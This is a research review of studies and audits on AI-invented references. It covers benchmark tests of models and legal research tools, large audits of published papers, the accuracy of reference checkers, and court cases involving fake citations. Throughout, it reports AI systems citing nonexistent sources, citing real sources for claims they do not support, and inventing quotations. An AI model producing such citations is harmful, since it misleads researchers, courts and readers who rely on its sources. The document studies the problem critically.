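### Invented references and unsupported claims

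More recent studies compare two parts of a statement: the reference and the model's claim about what the source contains. Fan and colleagues did this with 950 difficult opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers. Except in programming, the instructions required a citation for every factual claim.

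The judge sampled up to five cited claims from each answer, searched for the sources and read their full text where it could. A claim failed on its reference if the source didn't exist or any detail of the citation was wrong. It failed on its content if the source did not fully support it. For research questions, the results were as follows, with the middle column calculated by subtracting reference failures from all failures:

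| Model | Reference fails | Reference passes, claim unsupported | Neither fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

In all four rows, a sound reference with an unsupported claim was more common than a bad reference. Search removed most of the reference failures. It also reduced the unsupported share among claims with a sound reference, from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's overall figure for unsupported claims doesn't show this improvement because far more of the references were sound with search.

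Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to PDFs, which the models could not open from search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to read and summarise correctly, so the gap between the two models may reflect which sources they used as much as how accurately they summarised them.

These rates are high partly because half the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and because the judge was strict. It failed one reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645, so the first column includes real works cited with small errors. It also failed any claim that the source supported only in part.

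Search helped about as much with medical guidelines, but less consistently in law and programming. In law, GPT-5.2's overall failure rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. In programming, where the judge assessed whole answers, search halved the failure rate for GPT-5.2 but slightly raised it for Opus 4.5. Invented functions and parameters were more common in programming answers than invented packages. Fan and colleagues suggest that code and citation errors share a cause, which is that function names and paper titles recur across the web, while details of how a function behaves or what a paper contains appear mostly in the full source.

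Outside programming, failure rates also rose with each turn of a conversation, and 4% to 20% of the bad references in a first answer, depending on the model, reappeared in later answers.

In a separate short-answer test, Fan and colleagues asked models identically worded questions about obscure real artworks and papers and about made-up ones, including requests for authors and DOIs. The models gave false answers more often about the real items and abstained more often about the made-up ones. This is better evidence that a little familiarity encourages invention than the earlier comparisons between unrelated tests.

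Invented references are rarer still when models work with specialist databases. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three open models ten biomedical search tools and unsolved research questions. Of the 4,863 identifiers the models cited, about 35, or 0.7%, did not exist. An earlier version of the check found more than ten times as many because it counted temporary server errors as missing records.

A language model then compared each real record's title and abstract with the claim. It rated 15.9% of the records as not supporting their claims, while a second model from another company rated 10.6% that way. The first model rated another 46.7% as giving partial support. Fan and colleagues' strict rule would count those as failures too, which would raise the rate to about 63%. Whether partial support counts as failure can explain much of the gap between published rates of unsupported citation.

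A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. In one of Jeong's examples, a model gave a roughly correct figure for a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy and named the right trial, but substituted the PubMed number of an eye study. A reader who checked only the figure would miss the error. Jeong's rate counts both such substitutions and claims that misdescribe the intended paper.

Research agents that write long reports also cite working links that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with web search. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for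 GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The method probably overstates the problem. If a paragraph had only one citation, at the end, the program applied it to every sentence before it, whether or not the model meant it to. It also judged each source separately, so a sentence that correctly combined two sources could fail twice. If longer searches led to denser reports, these rules could explain part of the steep fall. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises another benchmark, in which cited pages supported 78% of claims from OpenAI's research agent and 94% of those from Claude with search.

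### Strict and free demands for citations

The wording of a request may affect what kind of error a model makes. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different citation requirements. A program looked up the references in three databases. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written from unconstrained prompts more often contained unsupported conceptual claims.

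The result is plausible, since a model that must cite something can only guess when it has nothing to cite. But 36 documents is an average of nine per system, with fewer for each system under each requirement, and errors in references from the same document may not be independent.

The sample is large enough to suggest the direction of the effect as a hypothesis, but too small to establish its size or rank the four systems. It is also too small to support Davis and Mahmoud's broader conclusion that hallucination depends on the structure of the task rather than simply on the difficulty of the topic. A database search can show that a reference is missing, but a person has to judge whether a conceptual claim lacks support. Judging more or less strictly could change the measured proportions of the two kinds of error.

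### Real cases cited for things they do not say

Unsupported claims are a particular concern for lawyers because a quick check can miss that a real case is cited for the wrong rule. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them publicly before the test, and graded the answers by hand. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025.

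They call an answer *misgrounded* if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it, and *ungrounded* if it is correct but cites nothing for its key points. They count incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and ungrounded answers and refusals as incomplete:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
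| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | about 17% |

These figures are shares of answers, and an answer fails if it contains even one bad claim. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so length could explain part of the difference between the two tools' results. The last column also includes plain errors of law, so it doesn't measure how often the tools misused a real case.

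In four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues print, the answer was the opposite of what the court had decided. Another answer stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company being sued. When asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis cited a real case that a different judge had decided.

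Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, and in many of those answers, the retrieved material seemed relevant. Poor retrieval was the most common factor for Lexis, contributing to 47% of its hallucinated answers. Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that Westlaw removed citations to overruled cases after writing the text, which would leave readers no source to check for the least reliable claims.

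The tests took place between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the products have changed since. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the same collection. With search on, 33% of Claude Opus 4.5's cited legal claims failed, as did 36% of GPT-5.2's. These results show that the questions were still hard for strong models in late 2025, but they don't show whether the legal tools have improved, because these are general models and the figures count claims rather than answers.

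### Quotations

A quotation makes a stricter claim than a paraphrase because the source must contain its exact words. Models can easily learn to use quotation marks and a formal style, but the exact wording of a little-read passage is close to an arbitrary fact. Models without search are therefore likely to invent quotations from all but the most repeated texts, though none of these studies measures how often they do.

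Magesh and colleagues give the nearest example. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that states that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot extend them. The rules contain no such paragraph. The tool apparently took the idea from a 1996 court decision it had retrieved and attributed it to the rules.

Checking whether a source supports a statement can miss an invented quotation. Fan and colleagues told their legal judge to accept a paraphrase if it was clearly equivalent to the source, so a made-up sentence in quotation marks could pass if it summarised the case correctly. To catch it, a checker has to search the source for the exact words.

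Models also make the opposite mistake of presenting someone's real words as a plain statement of fact. In one of the errors that Min and colleagues examined, PerplexityAI repeated a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman almost word for word, without quotation marks or the journalist's name.

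## Audits of published papers and court filings

Before a paper is published, its authors, an editor and usually some reviewers have a chance to catch invented references. The person who signs a court filing has the same chance. Audits of these documents count the errors these people missed, so the results depend on both how often models invent things and how carefully people check.

### An estimate from 111 million references

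The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references extracted from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical articles from peer-reviewed journals. The researchers used a random tenth of its recent papers.

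The researchers looked up every title in two large indexes of scholarly work and found no match for about 5% of references. Many of these cited web pages or news articles, or had titles that the program had misread. After a language model removed the references to web pages and news articles and the researchers extracted the titles again, 1.5% were still unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of these, but the rest still included real works that no index covers.

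Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide which of the remaining references were invented. They relied on the fact that the unmatched share had been fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose. They treat the earlier level as ordinary error and count only the excess as hallucination. Their estimates for August 2025 are:

| Archive | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
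|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these archives for all of 2025, assuming the trends continued to December. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total. The SSRN number looks low for its rate. Together they imply about 40,000 references in August, but the SSRN data contain 26.8 million, which would average several hundred thousand a month if they cover the same years as the arXiv data.

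Subtracting a baseline corrects well for steady sources of error. A journal that no index covers adds about as much to the unmatched share in 2021 as in 2025, so its effect cancels out. But anything else that raised the unmatched share after 2022 would count as hallucination, including fraud that involved no AI.

Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that AI was the main cause. Hallucination rates were higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more statistical signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of these signs. This does not prove that AI was the main cause, because authors who have a model write for them may also be less careful in other ways.

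The method can also miss fabrications. It accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference that other authors have copied can pass as real. It checks only titles, so a real title with an invented DOI or page range passes too.

The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that people began using chatbots to collect references around then, as search and research agents became available.

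### Who cites invented papers, and who gets the credit

Most of the growth in unmatched references came from papers with only a few of them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. A handful of authors submitting wholly machine-written papers therefore can't explain the increase. SSRN comes closest to fitting that explanation, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points on the same two measures.

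Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing hallucinated references with other papers from the same field and time. In the papers with hallucinated references, the last-named author, often the senior one, had published less by 2022 than last authors in the comparison group, by 62% on arXiv, 63% on bioRxiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Rates of hallucinated references were highest for papers with one author or a small team.

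Newcomers may use language models more, and they may also be less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar. The comparison can't separate these two explanations. In a large team, more people have a chance to notice an unfamiliar title.

The names attached to invented titles on arXiv were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any actual researcher, so models often invent the authors along with the title. The researchers whose names did match tended to be prominent. They had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those credited in comparable real references, and male names were 6.4 percentage points more common.

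This preference for prominent authors fits the tests in which models recalled well-cited papers best, since a model is most likely to put a made-up title with names that appear often in its training data. But the real references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors, which Zhao and colleagues call suggestive evidence. The preference may therefore apply to everything a model recommends, including real papers.

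### Why the *Lancet* count is so much smaller

In May 2026, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, reported an audit of 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central. The papers dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and the share of papers affected rose steeply:

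| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Topaz and colleagues' total for three years is half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for a single month in the same archive. The gap remains when the dates are closer. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or about 0.013% of the references they could check. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for August, about 20 times as high.

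Much of the difference probably comes from which references each group could check. Topaz and colleagues began with 125.6 million references but kept only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number. Their program fetched the record for each number and compared it with the details in the citing paper. But publishers and archives commonly add these numbers by searching for the cited work, and that search won't find a paper that doesn't exist. Invented references are therefore likely to be among the 23% that the audit left out because they had no number.

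Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded 23% as mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed doesn't index. The gap would close if a small share of these references were invented. If all the hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate were in this group, they would make up only about 1.2% of it.

The two groups also counted different things. Topaz and colleagues counted a mismatch as a fabrication only after applying several filters. A program removed references that it had misread, and a language model removed those that merely shortened or reworded a real title. The researchers then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If they found the cited work under a different number, they recorded an ordinary error. Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess over a baseline, so they can't tell which individual references belong to it.

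Three reviewers checked 500 entries from the *Lancet* audit and estimated that 91% of the references it labels as fabricated really are. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications it missed. The count of 4,046 references is best read as a minimum, and anyone can look up the references in it. The figure of 8,140 a month is a broader estimate that depends on the baseline. Both groups found that fabricated references rose sharply from mid-2024.

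CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives more detail from the letter. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. Review articles had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, compared with 10.6 for other papers. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, with each fake tailored to the paper's narrow subject and attributed to real urologists.

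### Conference papers and a sample from large publishers

In smaller audits, a person can check every suspicious reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. A program flagged a reference if no title in the databases was at least 90% similar to its own. The researchers then searched for each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping when they confirmed that one was invented or had none left to check.

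An audit of six conferences found 20 papers with an invented reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the six, 3.7% of papers had one. These are minimum figures, because the program checked only references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv. The audit defined "invented" fairly broadly, including references that resembled a real paper but had at least two important details wrong, such as the title and the authors.

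Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, provide the clearest comparison with the years before ChatGPT. They checked citations in papers from four supercomputing conferences in 2021 and 2025. In 2021 they found no citation whose title was missing from the cited location. In 2025 they found 38, in 13 of 353 papers, across all four conferences. Some were rewordings of a real title, but each conference had at least one for which they could find no similar paper. They also found 46 citations in which most of the listed authors were wrong, some of which are among the 38.

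Fabrications also increased in computing education, but later. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 confirmed fabrications in 14 papers. At SIGCSE, the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The company sampled just over 4,000 publications from 2025, across five large publishers and all subjects, and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The true rate in the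 sample is probably higher, because several hundred lower-ranked publications also had suspicious references that nobody checked.

The best-known audit covers NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, found invented citations in 53 of its 4,841 accepted papers. Set beside the others, the shares for 2025 are:

| Publications from 2025 | Number | Share with an invented reference |
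|---|---|---|
| Four supercomputing conferences | 353 | 3.7% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 10,606 | 2.6% |
| Five large publishers | about 4,000 | 1.6% |
| NeurIPS | 4,841 | 1.1% |
| PubMed Central, open access | Not given for 2025 alone | 0.2% |

The differences are weak evidence of which field is most careless, because the auditors checked different references and the two lowest figures come from the audits that relied most on automated filtering or a vendor's own program.

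*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* sorts 100 of the NeurIPS citations by type of error. Sixty-six were entirely invented, 27 mixed real details with false ones, and 4 had a valid identifier that belonged to a different work. Two contained leftover placeholder text, and one was classed as a "semantic" hallucination.

These proportions describe only the citations that a checker flagged, and wholly invented papers are the easiest to flag. A real paper cited with the wrong page numbers and one wrong co-author would probably not have made the list of 100. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 directly, real papers with some wrong details outnumbered nonexistent ones four to one.

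### How often the checkers are wrong

Automated checkers flag many references that turn out to be real. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, of which 295 contained an invented reference. Most of the rest were flagged because the software had misread a title or the databases lacked a real work. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 of 464 candidates. Of the 100 most suspicious publications in the *Nature* analysis, 22 had only genuine references and 13 were unclear.

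The more flagged references a paper has, the more likely it is to contain an invented one, since software errors rarely occur together in the same reference list. In Sakai and colleagues' data, 5% of papers with one flag contained an invented reference, compared with 61% of papers with four flags and all ten papers with nine or more. But about two thirds of the papers with invented references had only one or two flags, so a conference that investigated only heavily flagged papers would miss most cases.

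In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured the problem with a test set of 2,526 references, knowing which were real. The table gives results for some of the checkers on the main part of that set. Unless its name mentions a database or a program, each checker is a language model working from memory.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
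| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |
| The researchers' program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

Because invented references are rare, a checker with a 16% false-alarm rate would be wrong about most of the references it flags. Suppose 4 references in 1,000 are invented, about the arXiv rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch nearly all four but also flag about 160 real ones, so only about one flag in 45 would be right. The two-stage checker in the last row would flag about 37 real ones, and one flag in ten would be right. Its score probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers developed the checker alongside the test.

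Language models working from memory tend to flag papers that appeared after their knowledge cutoff. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases did not reduce false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Some of the bad references in *HALLMARK* are real papers listed under the wrong conference. When the researchers changed how they scored these, a different checker came first. Conferences haven't agreed on a definition, though some already reject papers over hallucinated references. For ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions and sent 9,000 for manual checking. About 1,000 manuscripts had at least one flagged citation. According to Naddaf and Quill, the organisers rejected those with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how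 many there were.

### What moderators and journals stop

Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't check reference lists systematically, so they probably rejected the papers for other faults. Since arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to it appeared on the site.

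The evidence on how well journals catch fake references seems contradictory. Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which its chief executive takes as a sign that publishers catch a large share. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month over fake references. But Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

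Both can be true if journals deal with invented references mainly by rejecting the paper. Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that were later published, so their sample excludes papers that editors rejected. Their result suggests that once a paper is accepted, nobody corrects its reference list. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere without changing it.

In PubMed Central, fabrication rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth. Across the tenths in between, they ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no trend.

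Corrections after publication are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his group had flagged were still uncorrected.

### Court filings

Courts became aware of the problem in 2023, when a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Unlike a scientific paper, a court filing has an opponent with a strong reason to look up every case it cites.

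Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the main database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It records decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. The database had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded it two days later. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives the total as more than 2,000 in mid-November.

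Vaquill's breakdown covers the 1,492 American entries:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, 2023 | 4 |
| Lawyers, 2024 | 14 |
| Lawyers, 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyers, 2026 to early October | 361 |

The rise among lawyers is too steep to come only from better record-keeping, though judges and opponents have also learned what to look for. The numbers aren't error rates, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Some entries record only a warning, and 116 of the 587 entries for lawyers show a professional sanction.

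The database can't show which chatbot is least reliable either. Of the entries for lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Of the 117 that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and 30 to 40 mention products made for lawyers. The tests of legal research tools had already documented errors in those products. ChatGPT may be named most often because of how many people use it.

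Britain has fewer recorded cases. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of suspected and confirmed ones, which reached 100 in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

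Not all of the 25 involve invented law. In an assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the four-year sentence in place.

In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, decided on 29 October 2026, a 14-year-old boy challenged the decision to prosecute him for something he had allegedly done at 11. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the High Court's judgment records that a senior prosecutor relied on a case that does not exist, *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, and referred to it three times in her written reasons for continuing the prosecution. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The false citation was discovered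 only after the prosecution service disclosed the written reasons in October and the boy's lawyers examined them.

The invented citation has the right form, with a year, the abbreviation for the criminal division of the Court of Appeal, and a number. The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Guardian's report. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not change the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, so she may have found it without opening a chatbot.

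### Proving that AI was responsible

On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted this and said she had not checked the citations properly, but she could not explain how they got into the brief. She said that no generative AI had been used to write that part. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It made no finding about where the cases came from, because lawyers must verify their citations however they produce them.

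Axis Intelligence's public tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway. As Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out, the entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but still gave generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's own rules exclude judgments that don't establish the origin of a false citation. The denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, so the system should be listed as "unknown".

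Charlotin's rules are looser. He includes cases where a court only implied that AI was used, and some where someone alleged it but nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call. For more than half of the American lawyers in his database, the record doesn't include the name of a tool or, in many cases, an admission of AI use. AI is still the most likely explanation for most of them, since lawyers rarely filed invented cases before 2023, but any single entry could be wrong about the cause.

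It is also hard to tell whether a language model invented a reference in a scientific paper. All four conferences in the study by Bienz and colleagues required authors to disclose the use of AI, but none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations. In one paper, a link to a real source carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, though the authors had disclosed only help with grammar. Topaz and colleagues found signs of *paper mills*, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. The same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal, which contained 15 fabricated references in total. Paper mills can invent references with or without a language model.

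An author can also cite an invented reference without using AI, by copying it from a database. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly presented at ACL in 2024. No such paper exists, but at least one later paper cites it. In another of their examples, an error in a database entry for a real paper had spread to hundreds of later citations.

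Bienz and colleagues report that one of the invented titles appeared on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers. The document had empty figures and bulleted lists in place of text, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

Sometimes an author confirms that a faulty citation came from a language model. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac noticed that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* cited a work of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled one of his preprints, but the reference placed it in *Nature* and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that the citation was a corrupted suggestion from a language model. Without that statement, human carelessness would also have been a possible explanation. The journal corrected the citation in March 2026.

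The evidence that AI is responsible is much stronger for the overall increase than for any single reference. Bienz and colleagues found no such citations in 2021, and the large audits found the sharpest rise after chatbots came into wide use. Topaz and colleagues did not determine the cause. Paper mills and copied database entries may have contributed, but neither explains why the increase appears across so many fields at once.

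### What the audits leave out

The rate of invented references in print can't be converted into a rate for the model, because nobody records the references that an author took from a chatbot, looked up and deleted. Suppose chatbots supply 2% of the references in arXiv papers and invent a fifth of those, and authors remove none of the inventions. About 0.4% of all references would be invented, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues estimate. The result would be the same if chatbots supplied 20% of the references and invented a fifth of those, but authors removed nine out of ten inventions.

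The low rates in print don't contradict the much higher ones from tests that ask models for citations. The rate in print may be rising because more people are using models or checking their output less, so the rise doesn't show that models are getting worse. Most papers printed in 2025 that were written with a model's help used one that has since been replaced. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely fabricated citation, and they expect such errors to become less common. But Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for references in bulk and found a large share invalid, and the rate in the *Lancet* audit was still rising in early 2026.

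Court databases include a false citation only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and the court publishes the decision. Lee told the Guardian that the known cases may be a small fraction of the total, because many rulings from lower courts never appear. A case that settles early may leave no ruling. Differences between countries in the number of entries mostly reflect how much their courts publish.

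Auditors count only what they can look up, which is the most serious limit on what their audits show about what models invent. A program can check millions of titles against an index, but no index lists every true date, measurement or quotation, so nobody has run a comparable audit of the sentences around the references. The thousands of invented citations in print therefore do not show that models invent citations more often than anything else.

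Even among citation errors, the audits are more likely to catch the simplest kind. Zhao and colleagues think real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common than invented titles, and harder to detect. The tests of long answers support this view, at least for models that can search. Hicks notes that AI can also produce arguments in court filings that subtly damage the client's own position. Opponents have an incentive not to point these out.

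Zhao and colleagues argue that errors are probably more common in government reports, medical notes and journalism, which lack science's indexes and layers of review. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure errors in any of these. The statement that the police officer had Copilot write shows how hard measuring them would be. It gave a mother's account of her own experience, so the only ways to identify false sentences were to check the interview transcript or ask her.
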